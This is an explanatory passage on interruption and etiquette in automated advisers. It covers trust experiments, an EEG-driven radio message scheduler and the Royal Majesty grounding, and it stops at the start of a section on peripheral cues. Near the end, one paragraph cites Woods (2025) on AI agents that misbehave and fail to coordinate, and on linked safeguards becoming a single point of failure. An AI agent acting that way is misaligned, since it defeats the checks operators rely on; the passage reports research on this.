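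*Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* (Parasuraman and Miller, 2004) defines etiquette broadly, as the required and forbidden behaviours that let people read meaning and intent into actions. Etiquette therefore means appropriate conduct, which sometimes requires an interruption. *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a pilot who is landing. It would be wrong to interrupt the pilot with a baseball score, but right to interrupt with the news that the landing gear has malfunctioned. Waiting for a quieter moment to report the malfunction would be bad etiquette, even if the delay seemed considerate.

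### The subordinate who cries wolf

Parasuraman and Miller used the idea to reinterpret some well-known failures. Pilots made little use of early versions of TCAS, the collision-warning system on airliners, because they thought it gave too many alarms, even though users of such systems are trained to accept and investigate some false alarms. Parasuraman and Miller compare the system to a junior crew member who keeps crying wolf. The captain comes to see him or her as unreliable and as making improper demands on a superior's time. They see the opposite fault, a failure to notify the crew, in the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty.

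Frequent false alarms give operators reason to comply less, which explains much of this without a theory of manners. The comparison with a subordinate adds the burden of being summoned, and so implies that pilots would tolerate the same number of false alarms better if each demanded less attention. We cannot test this with the history of TCAS, because the false alarms and the demand for attention occurred together. Parasuraman and Miller accepted that they were only offering interpretations, and ran an experiment to get firmer evidence.

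### Sixteen people and an engine monitor

Sixteen people took part, some of them general aviation pilots and the rest non-pilots. They used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a flight simulator often used to study automation. Participants steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand throughout, which was meant to keep them as busy as the operator of a real high-risk system. They also had to monitor the engines and diagnose faults, with help from an automated adviser modelled on the engine displays of modern airliners.

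The adviser tracked the engine readings, detected possible faults and displayed text telling the participant what to check and when. In a typical message, it reported that the engine pressure ratio was approaching the yellow zone and asked the participant to check it and compare it with the exhaust gas temperature. It added that engine 1 might have flamed out (stopped burning fuel). The advice was correct for either six or eight of every ten malfunctions.

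Parasuraman and Miller combined each level of reliability with two styles of communication. They called good etiquette "non-interruptive" and "patient", and poor etiquette "interruptive" and "impatient":

| | Good etiquette | Poor etiquette |
|---|---|---|
| Before advice appeared | Five seconds' warning | No warning |
| If the participant was already making the requested check | No advice | Advice anyway |
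| Next query | Only after the participant had finished the current one | Before the participant had finished |

Participants noticed the difference in etiquette that the experimenters intended. In interviews, one who had used the interruptive adviser said of its behavior during a diagnosis, "I hated it when it kept interrupting me." Another liked the patient version because it came on only when needed.

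Participants diagnosed significantly more faults correctly when the advice was 80% reliable than when it was 60% reliable. At both levels of reliability, they also did significantly better with the patient adviser than with the interruptive one. Participants with patient advice that was 60% reliable did almost as well as those with interruptive advice that was 80% reliable. Trust ratings also rose with both reliability and good etiquette.

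This near-equality gives a rough measure of how much patience helps. The patient adviser is 20 percentage points less reliable than the interruptive one (60% against 80%), so if operators perform almost as well with it, its patience must make up for nearly all of the difference. Designers would find that attractive, since delaying a message is usually easier than improving a fault detector.

Parasuraman and Miller found no significant difference between the two mixed cases, but sixteen people are too few to show that the two were equal. Even if every participant had tried every version, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it averaged at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which here measures how much the difference varied from person to person. A smaller advantage for the more reliable adviser could have gone unnoticed.

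### What patience consisted of

A larger problem is that the patient adviser differed from the interruptive one in three ways, each of which could have helped whether or not participants thought about manners.

A five-second warning gives a person time to rehearse what they were doing, as in the experiment by Trafton and colleagues. Leaving out redundant advice reduces the number of interruptions and raises the share of messages that contain something new. Waiting for the participant to finish a query is a simple form of mediated interruption that lets them complete the check they are making.

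Better pacing could produce the near-equality by itself, without anyone feeling insulted. Suppose, using invented rates, that people hurried by the interruptive adviser accept all its advice, while people with the patient one have time to check it and catch half its mistakes. With interruptive advice that is 80% reliable, they diagnose eight faults in ten correctly. With patient advice that is 60% reliable, they also diagnose eight correctly, six by following the advice and two by catching its mistakes.

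To separate the effects of the three features, an experimenter would need eight versions of the adviser, or 16 if each were tested at two levels of reliability. That would require far more than 16 people.

Parasuraman and Miller considered one rival explanation, that any interruption would have harmed performance. They gave a control group of four people general reminders, such as to keep flying but not forget to check the engines for malfunctions. In the non-intrusive version, the reminders came after a warning and were withheld if the participant was busy with a diagnosis. In the intrusive version, they came without warning, whatever the participant was doing.

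Reliability still significantly affected diagnosis and trust in this group, but intrusiveness affected neither. Parasuraman and Miller concluded that the harm in the main experiment came from rudeness, meaning specific instructions that nagged people to do what they were already doing. The general reminders were easier to ignore.

Results from four people are very weak evidence. Even if all four tried both versions, the average difference would need to be about two standard deviations to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. Finding an effect in one group but not in another also does not show that the groups differ.

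The control group still provides weak evidence that the content of the messages mattered and that bad timing alone was not to blame. Reliability had an effect on the same four people, and in the main experiment patience had nearly as large an effect as reliability, so an equally strong effect of intrusiveness would have had some chance of appearing in the control group too. But a redundant instruction also wastes attention, and a specific one takes longer to rule out than a general reminder. The control group's results cannot separate the effect of this wasted attention from the effect of feeling nagged.

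### Changing the tone and keeping the timing

If rudeness itself harms performance, a rude tone should lower it even when the timing stays the same. Parasuraman later helped test this in a fire-fighting simulation. In *Could you be a little nicer?*, de Visser, Shaw and colleagues (2009) asked 14 people to monitor a group of unmanned vehicles and send them to rescue locations on request. An automated assistant recommended an allocation for each request in a friendly or a rude tone of voice, and was either 80% or 60% reliable.

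Participants were more accurate when the voice was rude. Situation awareness, measured by asking participants questions during the task, was lower with the friendly, 60% reliable assistant than in any other condition. These results were preliminary and the sample was even smaller than in 2004, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if politeness simply helped.

A much larger test at Clemson University also found no general advantage for politeness. In *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, Guyton (2021) tried to address the 2004 experiment's small sample, single high-risk setting and lack of a workload measure. The analysis covered 204 students working online. Half matched taxis with their nearest customers. The others did the same puzzle as a battlefield task, matching friendly units with enemy ones, so that mistakes would seem to matter more.

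Each student completed four blocks of 50 matches, with ten seconds per match. An automated assistant either listed the possible pairs in random order or ranked them from best to worst, and its calculations were right 60% or 80% of the time. Its feedback after each answer was either polite or rude. The polite version praised correct answers and apologised when giving bad news, while the rude version might tell a student "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare".

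| | Polite feedback | Rude feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches, taxi task | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| Correct matches, battlefield task | 65.6% | 65.3% |
| Total trust out of 400, taxi task | 225 | 224 |
| Total trust out of 400, battlefield task | 222 | 222 |

Students who received rude feedback performed better in the taxi task but no differently in the battlefield task. Trust was almost identical throughout. The students who received rude feedback reported a higher workload, but only in the battlefield task. They were also less confident that they could have managed without the assistant.

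Guyton suggests that rudeness may have kept students alert or made the task feel more important. But the rude feedback was also shorter after a correct answer and used red after a mistake, while the polite feedback used no colour there. Students may have responded to the brevity or the red, so the experiment did not fully isolate the effect of tone. The previous experiment had the same problem with timing.

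The advantage in the taxi task is also less certain than it looks. The statistical test treated each student's four blocks as if they had come from different people, but a good player tends to do well in all four. If the correlation between blocks were about 0.3, a standard correction would reduce the result to borderline significance. The evidence that politeness had no large benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence that rudeness had one.

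The published version, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), focuses more on reliance. Bad etiquette made people depend more on the assistant, which improved performance when the assistant was most capable, meaning that it ranked the options and was 80% reliable. Students may have followed the ranking more often because the feedback had made them less confident in their own judgement. Greater dependence helps only when the assistant is better at the task than the person.

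Politeness between people may have less effect than theories of etiquette suggest. *Please and no, thank you* reports 12 experiments on requests and refusals, in which adding a polite word to a request did not significantly increase compliance. Adding "please" to a badly timed software alert would probably help little. However, Guyton cites a 2018 study by Yang and Dorneich, which found that appropriate etiquette in automated tutors improved students' motivation, confidence, satisfaction and performance. Discouraged learners may stop trying, so tone could well matter more in a lesson than in a cockpit.

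No larger experiment seems to have repeated the original changes in timing by late 2026. Guyton kept the two levels of reliability from 2004 but gave feedback after each decision, when there was no longer anything to interrupt. The best-supported part of the original finding is therefore that it helps to give warning, leave out redundant advice and let people finish what they are doing. This also agrees with research on interruption. The evidence that feeling well or badly treated has a separate effect is limited and contradictory.

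*Politeness in machine-human and human-human interaction*, a panel that included Meyer, Miller, de Visser and Dorneich, also questioned how far human manners should apply to machines, and discussed whether even much more sophisticated systems should follow rules of their own. An engine monitor, for example, has no feelings to protect, so its users could cut it off or tell it to stay quiet without any of the redress Brown and Levinson describe.

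### Trust that a system has not earned

Parasuraman and Miller recognised that their main result might disturb some readers. If good etiquette can make up for poor reliability, a manufacturer could give a weak fault detector good manners instead of improving it. They replied that people performed best, and trusted the adviser most, when it was both reliable and well mannered, so good engineering was still needed.

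The reply shows that reliability still matters, but it only partly answers the worry. Trust should match what a system can do, but participants trusted the patient adviser more than the interruptive one when both were right equally often. A supervisor who trusts an adviser too much will check its advice less and may act on it when it is wrong.

Some of that extra trust may have been deserved, because people diagnosed more faults with the patient adviser even though its advice was no more accurate. To find out, an experimenter would have to look separately at the cases in which the advice was wrong. The extra trust was undeserved if good etiquette led people to accept more wrong advice, but deserved if the extra time helped them catch more mistakes. Parasuraman and Miller report correct diagnoses overall, not separately for those cases.

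The way an aid is presented can also lead people to trust it more than they should. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss had 41 students look for enemy targets in simulated radar images with the help of a detection aid. They told some students that the aid was highly advanced, with superior test scores, and others that it was obsolete. Both groups got advice of the same quality, along with a percentage giving the aid's confidence that a target was present.

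Of the 24 poor images for which the aid was 50% confident, half contained a target. Students whose aid was described as advanced reported a target in an average of 15.7 of the 24 images, compared with 12.8 for the other students. They also raised false alarms on 68% of the images without a target, compared with 58%. When the images were clear, the description did not significantly affect how often students reported a target.

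Spain and Bliss varied the aid's reputation, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about manners. It does suggest that a pleasing style would do most harm where the operator cannot easily check the advice. The fire-fighting study supports this concern, since situation awareness was lowest when an unreliable assistant had a friendly voice. But in the Clemson research, the rude version increased dependence. Either style could therefore lead operators to rely too heavily on a system, and a designer who measured only how much people liked the system would miss the problem in both cases.

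## A radio scheduler that holds back messages when the user is busy

The patient engine adviser could wait for participants to finish a check because the simulator recorded what they were doing. A computer can record much less of what a platoon leader does on foot while watching the ground, keeping track of several squads and listening to a radio. Honeywell Laboratories therefore tried to use measurements of the body to tell how busy such a person was. Its Communications Scheduler, which the US Army and the defence research agency DARPA paid for, used the measurements to choose how to deliver each radio message.

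Dorneich and colleagues modelled the scheduler on a good human assistant, who usually stays out of the way but steps in when the boss is becoming overwhelmed. The scheduler is a form of mediated interruption. McFarlane's mediator estimated workload from the number of diplomats on the screen, while Honeywell's used brain and heart signals.

### How the scheduler worked

The user wore a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG) and a patch that recorded the heart's. Both sent data to a computer in a backpack. Software removed the traces of blinks and muscle movements, measured the strength of the brain signal in five frequency bands, and classified the user's workload as high or low. People show workload differently, so each user first did an easy and a hard version of the tasks to give the software examples of both states. The software classified workload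 correctly 70% to 95% of the time, depending on the person.

The experimenters had given every message a priority in advance. Priority and workload together determined its form:

| | Workload low | Workload high |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent message | A tone, then speech | A louder, more noticeable tone, then speech |
| Minor message | Speech without a tone | Text on a handheld device |

The texts worked much like silent alerts.

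The software began deferring minor messages when it classified the user's workload as high. It stopped only once the workload had fallen and the user had read all the waiting texts and pressed a button marked Messages Read. Until then, new minor messages joined the backlog even if the user was no longer busy.

This rule kept related messages together. Workload readings fluctuate, and a scheduler that followed each change would split a series of messages between the radio and the screen. A spoken report that a squad has moved again means little to someone who has not yet read where it went first. *Neuro-Physiologically-Driven Adaptive Automation to Improve Decision Making Under Stress* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2006), an earlier account of what appears to be the same test, gives another reason for the rule. A user who did not hear an expected message might not know whether the scheduler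 had diverted it or something had gone wrong in the mission.

### Eight volunteers in a field

Honeywell tested the scheduler outdoors in Minneapolis with eight men aged 21 to 42, none of whom had military experience. Each played a platoon leader in charge of three squads, with recorded voices as the other soldiers. He had five tasks:

- walk along a familiar route
- keep running totals of the civilians, enemies and friendly soldiers reported to him, while ignoring reports meant for two other platoon leaders
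- remember which squads were in position, and order the right one forward once all three were ready
- solve a simple maths problem whenever the handheld device beeped, which it did twice a minute
- stay aware of the wider mission, including the status of other teams.

Counting, directing the squads and solving the maths problems had high priority. Volunteers practised until they scored better than 90% on all tasks. In the low-load trials they received 3.8 messages a minute, none about the wider mission. In the high-load trials they did all five tasks and received 8.7 messages a minute. Each volunteer worked at both load levels, with and without the scheduler.

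| | High load, no scheduler | High load, scheduler | Low load, no scheduler | Low load, scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts correct | 67.4% | 95.7% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Correct squad sent | 68.2% | 95.8% | 92.2% | 100% |
| Time to respond to a maths alert | 8.6 s | 3.8 s | 4.9 s | 3.7 s |
| Questions about the wider mission correct | 30% | 0% | Not asked | Not asked |

Under high load, the improvements in counting and directing squads were statistically significant. Volunteers also found the work less demanding and less frustrating with the scheduler. They responded to maths alerts almost five seconds sooner, but this difference was not significant, and their answers were no more accurate.

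However, volunteers lost track of the wider mission when they had the scheduler. After each high-load trial, the experimenters asked three questions about the minor messages. Without the scheduler, volunteers answered an average of 0.9 correctly, so they were already missing most of this information. With it, they answered none correctly because they had not read the texts.

This loss was about as large, in percentage points, as the gain on either main task. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the unread messages contain. Dorneich and colleagues note that a commander needs to follow messages about other friendly units to avoid firing on them, and a scheduler that ranks such messages as minor could hide them when the commander is busiest.

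### What the test could not show

Logging faults left awareness data for only five of the eight volunteers. The published test statistic implies that all five did worse with the scheduler. If the scheduler had made no difference, all five would change in the same direction by chance one time in sixteen, so the result falls just short of the usual standard for significance. The loss of awareness is still hardly in doubt, since people cannot answer questions about messages they have not read. But data from five civilians cannot show how often trained officers would leave such messages unread. Response times were also available for only seven volunteers under high load and four under low load.

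Volunteers counted more accurately under high load with the scheduler than under low load without it. If the scheduler had only removed the extra messages, their scores should have returned to roughly the low-load level. Chance could explain the difference in a group this small. The scheduler may also have made the counting task itself easier if, as the 2006 account describes, it deferred minor messages from that task. The 2012 account instead describes deferred messages about the wider mission.

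If the later account is right, the outdoor test also shows little about whether the sensors helped. Minor messages came only in the high-load trials, so a rule that sent all of them to the handheld device could have produced the same gains without measuring brain activity.

An earlier experiment gives better evidence for using sensors to time messages. *A Joint Human-Automation Cognitive System to Support Rapid Decision-Making in Hostile Environments* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 12 people had to remember counts in a motion-capture laboratory. They did more than 150% better on memory tasks with a scheduler that delayed messages when sensors indicated high workload than with one that timed messages at random. The account does not give the underlying scores.

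### Messages that arrive but go unread

With deferral, the system can deliver a message that the recipient never looks at, while the sender may assume that the recipient knows what it says. An immediate interruption cannot fail in this way. This failure is closest to what Latorella calls oblivious dismissal, although here the designer has deliberately made the signal easier to miss.

The two accounts also differ on why the volunteers did not read the texts. According to the first, they had no time, but according to the second, they chose to ignore the texts in favour of more important tasks. The questions came at the end of the busy period, before the volunteers had a lull to catch up. The 2006 account calls the loss temporary, but neither account reports repeating the questions after the lull, so it is unclear whether awareness recovered.

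Catching up can take longer than it seems because new messages arrive in the meantime. Suppose, using invented figures, that three minor messages arrive every minute and the user is too busy to read them for five minutes, leaving a backlog of 15. If each takes five seconds to read, the user needs 75 seconds for the backlog and another 25 for the messages that arrive during the reading. At ten seconds each, catching up takes five minutes. The low-load periods in the 2006 account lasted about two minutes, which would be long enough at five seconds per message but not at ten. Deferral continues until the user has caught up, so a user who never catches up will stop hearing minor messages altogether.

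People also differ in how readily they check for messages on their own. When Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) had office workers turn off email notifications for a week, some opened their email more often than before and others less often. A designer who makes messages quieter cannot count on every user to check for them.

### Time limits, summaries and escalation

One remedy is to limit how long a message can wait. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani studied this approach, called bounded deferral, at Microsoft. An alert appears as soon as the user becomes free, or at a set deadline if the user is still busy. Their software monitored computer activity and nearby conversation instead of using brain sensors, and users wrote their own rules for what counted as busy.

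Among 113 employees, busy spells lasted an average of 43 seconds, and most ended within a minute or two. The researchers then applied different time limits to a week of email for two people, neither of whom had worked with the limits in place. They calculated from logs that a four-minute limit would have reduced alerts during busy times from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other. The method suits an office better than Honeywell's test, in which busy periods lasted about five minutes, so messages from the first minute would have started to interrupt before the busy period ended if the limit were four minutes.

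A summary of recent changes can help people catch up faster after an interruption. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes had 35 people watch about 50 aircraft on a simulated naval display for significant changes. Interruptions blanked the screen for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving. People who had a table of recent changes linked to the map missed no changes and reported them 57% faster than people who had only the map. A high-speed replay of the missed period slowed people down, but they still used it about 30 times in each 15-minute scenario.

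The table was less useful to people who had other tasks to do. In *Supporting dynamic change detection* (2016), 51 students defended a simulated ship by judging threats, assigning weapons and noticing changes. Those who had the table missed more changes and reported a higher workload. It helped only in a second experiment, where detecting changes was the sole task. A summary may therefore work well in a lull but give users one more thing to monitor when they are still overloaded.

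A scheduler can also check whether a message got through. In an early version of the Communications Scheduler, sensors estimated whether the user could take in a spoken message, partly from the brain's response to the tone before it. The scheduler repeated 72% of the messages that users failed to acknowledge, but also about 24% of those they had acknowledged. Awareness under high workload improved significantly among the 12 people tested. Detecting an unread text is much simpler, since the software can record whether anyone has opened it. Honeywell's scheduler required users to confirm that they had read the backlog, but used the confirmation only to determine when to stop deferring messages.

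An unread message could instead go to someone else. AAMI (2017), an association for medical technology, describes hospital software that applies set rules to suppress alarms, pass them to a clinician's pager or phone, or escalate them. AFCEA, an association for military communications, reported a similar idea in the Army programme, where messages for an overloaded leader could go to the second in command. The information could then be used without adding to the leader's workload, if the second in command is less busy and knows what to do with it. The evidence for escalation is weaker than for summaries, because both accounts describe how it could work without measuring whether people miss fewer messages.

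### Is workload sensing reliable enough?

Honeywell later tried its sensors on National Guard soldiers during a field exercise. *An Evaluation of Real-time Cognitive State Classification in a Harsh Operational Environment* (Dorneich, Mathan and colleagues, 2007) reports results for a platoon leader and a platoon sergeant. The researchers scored how well the software distinguished high from low workload, with 0.5 being no better than guessing and 1 being perfect. Using brain signals alone, the software scored 0.76 to 0.83 for the leader and 0.66 to 0.75 for the sergeant. Adding heart data raised the scores to 0.87 to 0.95 for the leader and 0.83 to 0.86 for the sergeant. The higher figure in each range came from training the software on nine-tenths of the person's data instead of half.

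Even the workload ratings treated as correct answers were uncertain, since the two experts who judged the soldiers' workload from video and other records agreed 83.6% of the time before settling their differences. Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues (2007), in *Iterative Experimental Design to Mature Cognitive State Classification Techniques*, concluded that the software must be fitted to each person and needs regular new baselines, because the signals change over time.

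Recent results are good in controlled conditions. In *EEG-Based Cognitive Load Classification During Landmark-Based VR Navigation* (2025), software distinguished two levels of workload with up to 90.8% accuracy, and three levels with 78.7%, while people navigated a virtual environment. *ProtoGIB-Workload* (2026), which includes data from air traffic controllers, calls recognising new users' workload without first collecting data from them "a formidable challenge", since brain signals vary widely between people even at the same workload. *FOCUS* (2026) and *Assessing Region-Level EEG Contributions to Cognitive Workload Prediction* (2026) also treat differences between tasks as a remaining difficulty.

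Even at 90% accuracy, the scheduler can defer many messages unnecessarily. Suppose it checks workload once a minute and wrongly classifies 10% of quiet minutes as busy. If the errors are independent, there is a 65% chance of at least one error in ten quiet minutes. Under Honeywell's rule, a single error starts diverting messages, and this continues until the user clears the backlog. Real errors tend to cluster, which would make false starts less frequent. Averaging the readings over a longer period would also help, but the scheduler would then respond later to real increases in workload.

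*Evaluation of an EEG-workload model in the Aegis simulation environment* (2005) proposed using brain signals to time alerts so that a warship's operators would not be interrupted when their workload was high. Classification has improved since then, but it would take a trial comparing sensor-based timing with a simple rule to show whether people work better when software times their alerts. For now, workload sensing is reliable enough to delay routine messages for someone who has calibrated the system and will certainly see them later, but not to be the only safeguard for a message that someone must read.

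## The grounding of the Royal Majesty after an unnoticed alarm

On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, a display showed a written message for about 33 hours indicating that the ship's satellite navigation had stopped working, but none of the officers took it in. On the evening of 10 June 1995, the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. It was 17 nautical miles (31 kilometres) from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

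The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, drew on the officers' testimony, tests of the equipment, and an automatic log of the ship's course and speed for its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

### A loose cable off Bermuda

The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June, with an autopilot following a programmed route. The autopilot got the ship's position from a GPS receiver, which was connected by cable to an antenna above the bridge. The cable lay loose on the roof, where people could trip over it, and someone had painted over it at least twice.

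At 12:52 the cable came away from the antenna far enough to interrupt the signal. The signal returned at 13:09 and failed for good less than three minutes later. Investigators could not determine why the cable had separated.

The receiver switched automatically to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. The estimate did not account for wind and current, which were pushing the ship west-southwest by about half a nautical mile an hour. This drift was too slow for anyone on board to feel, but over 33 hours it added up to the full 17 miles.

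### What the equipment signalled

When the receiver lost the satellites, it did four things:

- It gave a series of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm, that lasted one second in total.
- It displayed the letters SOL and DR, which stayed on the screen.
- It changed a marker in the data it sent to the autopilot from "valid" to "invalid".
- It closed a switch that could have set off an external siren or light, but the installer had not connected one.

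SOL was short for "solution" and meant that the receiver could not calculate a position from the satellites. DR stood for dead reckoning. Degani (2004), in *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*, gives the height of the symbols as about 3 millimetres. They were much smaller than the normal status information on the same screen, which measured only about 8 by 9 centimetres. Coordinates estimated by dead reckoning looked exactly like satellite ones.

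The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), an urgent letter sent two months after the accident, reports that the receiver was at the chart table, behind a wall and about 15 feet (4.6 metres) from the console where the officer on watch usually sat. An officer at the console was unlikely to hear the chirps or see the symbols. But officers also used the receiver's positions to record the ship's speed every hour, taking 32 readings between the failure and the grounding. The watch officers knew what SOL and DR meant, but all testified that they had not seen those symbols.

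Familiarity may have been part of the reason. The receiver had often lost its signal for a few minutes at a time, which the crew called "chopping". When this happened, the chirps sounded, SOL and DR appeared, and the radar map jumped about. Usually the autopilot also sounded a loud alarm, so officers had reason to wait for it and pay little attention to the small letters. The NTSB compared this with what Wiener and Curry in 1980 had called primary/backup inversion, in which people come to depend on a backup warning and stop checking the main indicator.

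### Why the loud alarm stayed silent

The autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and compared it with the receiver's. If the two were more than 200 metres apart, it sounded an alarm that people could hear about ten metres away. This was a useful check while the receiver had satellites. Afterwards, both positions came from the same compass and the same speed log:

receiver's position = last satellite position + distance travelled on the measured heading

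autopilot's position = last accepted position + distance travelled on the measured heading

The two estimates agreed almost perfectly, so the alarm could not detect the error, even when it grew to more than 150 times the alarm's limit. A separate alarm for leaving the planned track also used the receiver's position, so it could not detect the error either. The radar display used the same data, so it showed the ship on its planned route.

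The autopilot's software did not read the marker that labelled the data invalid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver that had lost its satellite signals to send blank fields, stop sending, or repeat its last position. Raytheon designed its receiver to send estimated positions instead, still labelled as GPS. The industry's data standard had no agreed way to show that a GPS receiver was using dead reckoning.

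A cruder receiver that froze at its last position when the signal failed would have been safer. The ship was travelling at about 21 knots (nautical miles an hour), so in about 20 seconds it would have been 200 metres from that position, far enough to trigger the loud alarm.

### The chances that followed

The ship also had Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio signals from the shore. It showed the correct position at the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign of an earlier fault. The chief officer testified to comparing the Loran-C and GPS positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and finding them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with Degani's figure of 14 miles for the ship's error at 17:00. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems. The ship's master had the officers plot its position on a chart every hour, but they copied the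 position from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the radar map, which contained the same error.

At about 18:45 the chief officer was expecting a buoy that marked the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and a target appeared on the radar in the right place. It was probably a different buoy, 15 miles from the expected one, and the ship happened to be about that far off course. Glare from the setting sun kept the chief officer from identifying the buoy by sight.

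The second officer took over at 20:00 and shortened the radar's range from 12 miles to 6, which kept Nantucket off the screen. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red ones, which were on radio towers on the island and not normally visible from the traffic lanes. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. He later explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and that the radar had perhaps failed to detect the buoy.

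The crews of two fishing boats also tried to radio the ship. They agreed in Portuguese that it was in the wrong place, but their calls in English conveyed no urgency. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer had not responded.

The depth alarm could not have given a useful warning as it was set. Officers normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but investigators found it set to 0 metres, the setting used in harbours, where the alarm would otherwise sound continuously. If it had been set to 3 metres, it might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

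Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, and again the second officer took no action. About ten minutes later the ship swerved. The master ran to the bridge, switched on a second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship grounded at 22:25 before the helmsman could respond.

### Silence as assurance

In *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, Parasuraman and Miller explain the crew's confidence in terms of etiquette. If a person had been responsible for recommending courses from the GPS signal, the officers could reasonably have expected that person to tell them when the signal was lost. On this account, they expected the same of the machine and took its silence to mean that all was well.

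The comparison understates the problem because, besides staying silent, the console kept showing the ship on its planned track. The human equivalent would be a navigator who has lost sight of every landmark but keeps confidently reporting exact positions. In Grice's account, listeners expect speakers to have grounds for what they say, and the officers were misled because they expected the same of the console.

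The NTSB agreed that the silent alarm had probably left the crew with no reason to suspect the GPS, but it considered depending on the alarm alone inappropriate, since good seamanship requires more than one source of position. It named four probable causes: the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's failure to train them adequately, flaws in the design of the equipment and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several cues. Parasuraman and Miller's summary mentions only the first two, which makes the Board seem less critical of the equipment than it was.

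The two accounts agree that the equipment did too little to alert the crew. But Parasuraman and Miller treat the officers' assumption as reasonable, whereas the Board expected professionals to check even when nothing seemed wrong.

Etiquette explains the long, uneventful ocean passage better than it explains the last two hours. By then, lookouts were reporting sightings to the second officer that did not fit the ship's supposed position, and missing notifications cannot explain why he disregarded the ones he received. The Board attributed this to a detailed, convincing map that had biased his judgement. But calling this "overreliance" describes the result more than the process behind it. In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) reconstruct the accident from the crew's perspective to examine how automation shaped the officers' assessments, and argue that automation changes the nature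 of people's work as well as the amount.

Silence between colleagues was also dangerous. The chief officer told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy and that the buoy had shown up on radar, but did not mention that he had been unable to identify it by sight. The master did not ask whether he had, and left reassured.

### When the information itself is unreliable

A receiver with frequent short dropouts seems to suit the silent icon that Obermayer and Nugent proposed for intermittent equipment, and SOL and DR worked much like one. But missing a quiet alert matters much more when it concerns information that other displays and alarms depend on. An officer who misses a notice that the ship's position is only an estimate can no longer trust the map, the chart or the absence of other alarms, whereas a missed notice about a faulty cabin light doesn't make the map less reliable.

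Suppose an off-track alarm detects 99% of departures from the route and never gives a false alarm. While it works, an officer who hears nothing can divide the odds that the ship is off track by 100. If the alarm's position data fail, it stays silent whether or not the ship is on track, so the officer learns nothing from its silence.

The NTSB recommended that critical alarms sound continuously until someone silences them. Such an alarm would have revealed the fault soon after the ship left Bermuda. But as the depth alarm shows, people may turn off an alarm that keeps sounding when there is no danger, and chopping would have given officers a similar reason to turn this one off.

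Delaying the alarm could have helped. Chopping generally lasted a few minutes, and the ship drifted only about 150 metres in ten minutes. An alarm set to sound after ten minutes of unbroken dead reckoning would not have sounded during most chopping, but would still have alerted the crew to the fault before the error reached 200 metres. The delay would have to be shorter near land, where currents are stronger and there is less room for error.

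After the accident, the ship's owner fitted a different receiver that has no dead-reckoning mode. When it loses the satellite signal, it sends a blank position, and the NTSB expected this to set off the autopilot's alarm immediately. Officers no longer have to notice a small label beside a plausible position to know that the signal is lost.

### Strong, silent, and wrong

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods describe some automation as "strong, silent, and wrong". It is strong if it has the authority to act by itself, silent if people cannot easily tell what it is doing or will do next, and wrong if its actions suit its model of the world but not the actual world. The Royal Majesty's autopilot was all three, because it steered the ship, gave no sign that its data had changed, and set a course that suited a position 17 miles from the ship's real one.

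The Royal Majesty's autopilot had less control than some automation, because the officers could take over the steering whenever they saw a reason to. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software acting on data from a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down against the pilots' efforts. A clear alert would probably have been enough on the ship, but the pilots also needed an effective way to stop the software and recover control.

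Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, interprets Dekker and Woods as asking designers to at least remove the silence, since nobody can prevent every error. Barshi, a NASA researcher, wants automation to show its current state, any change about to happen, and any condition preventing an expected change. Operators would also need training and "proper paranoia", an awareness that even very reliable equipment can misbehave at any moment.

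Dekker and Woods also want developers to treat this kind of misbehaviour as a leading hazard in risk analysis and testing. The NTSB made a similar recommendation in 1997. It concluded that a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out what would happen if each part failed, would probably have exposed the weaknesses in the ship's system. Disconnecting the antenna at sea and watching the console might have been enough to reveal them.

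In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) extends the argument to AI agents and summarises a new analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. They found that links between automated systems can turn supposedly independent safeguards into a single point of failure, as the shared compass and speed log did on the Royal Majesty. They also found that too many alerts can obscure the signals a crew needs to diagnose a fault, so announcing every change loudly would create a new problem. Woods suggests diagrams that show what the automation will do next, but only custom-made examples exist so far.

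## Peripheral signals for air traffic controllers and pilots

The letters on the Royal Majesty's receiver could help only someone who looked straight at them. Air traffic controllers and airline pilots face a similar problem with far more information, because they can look directly at only a small part of it at any moment. A peripheral cue can draw their attention to the rest if it is strong enough to notice but not so strong that it disrupts their current task.

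### What people notice at the edge of vision

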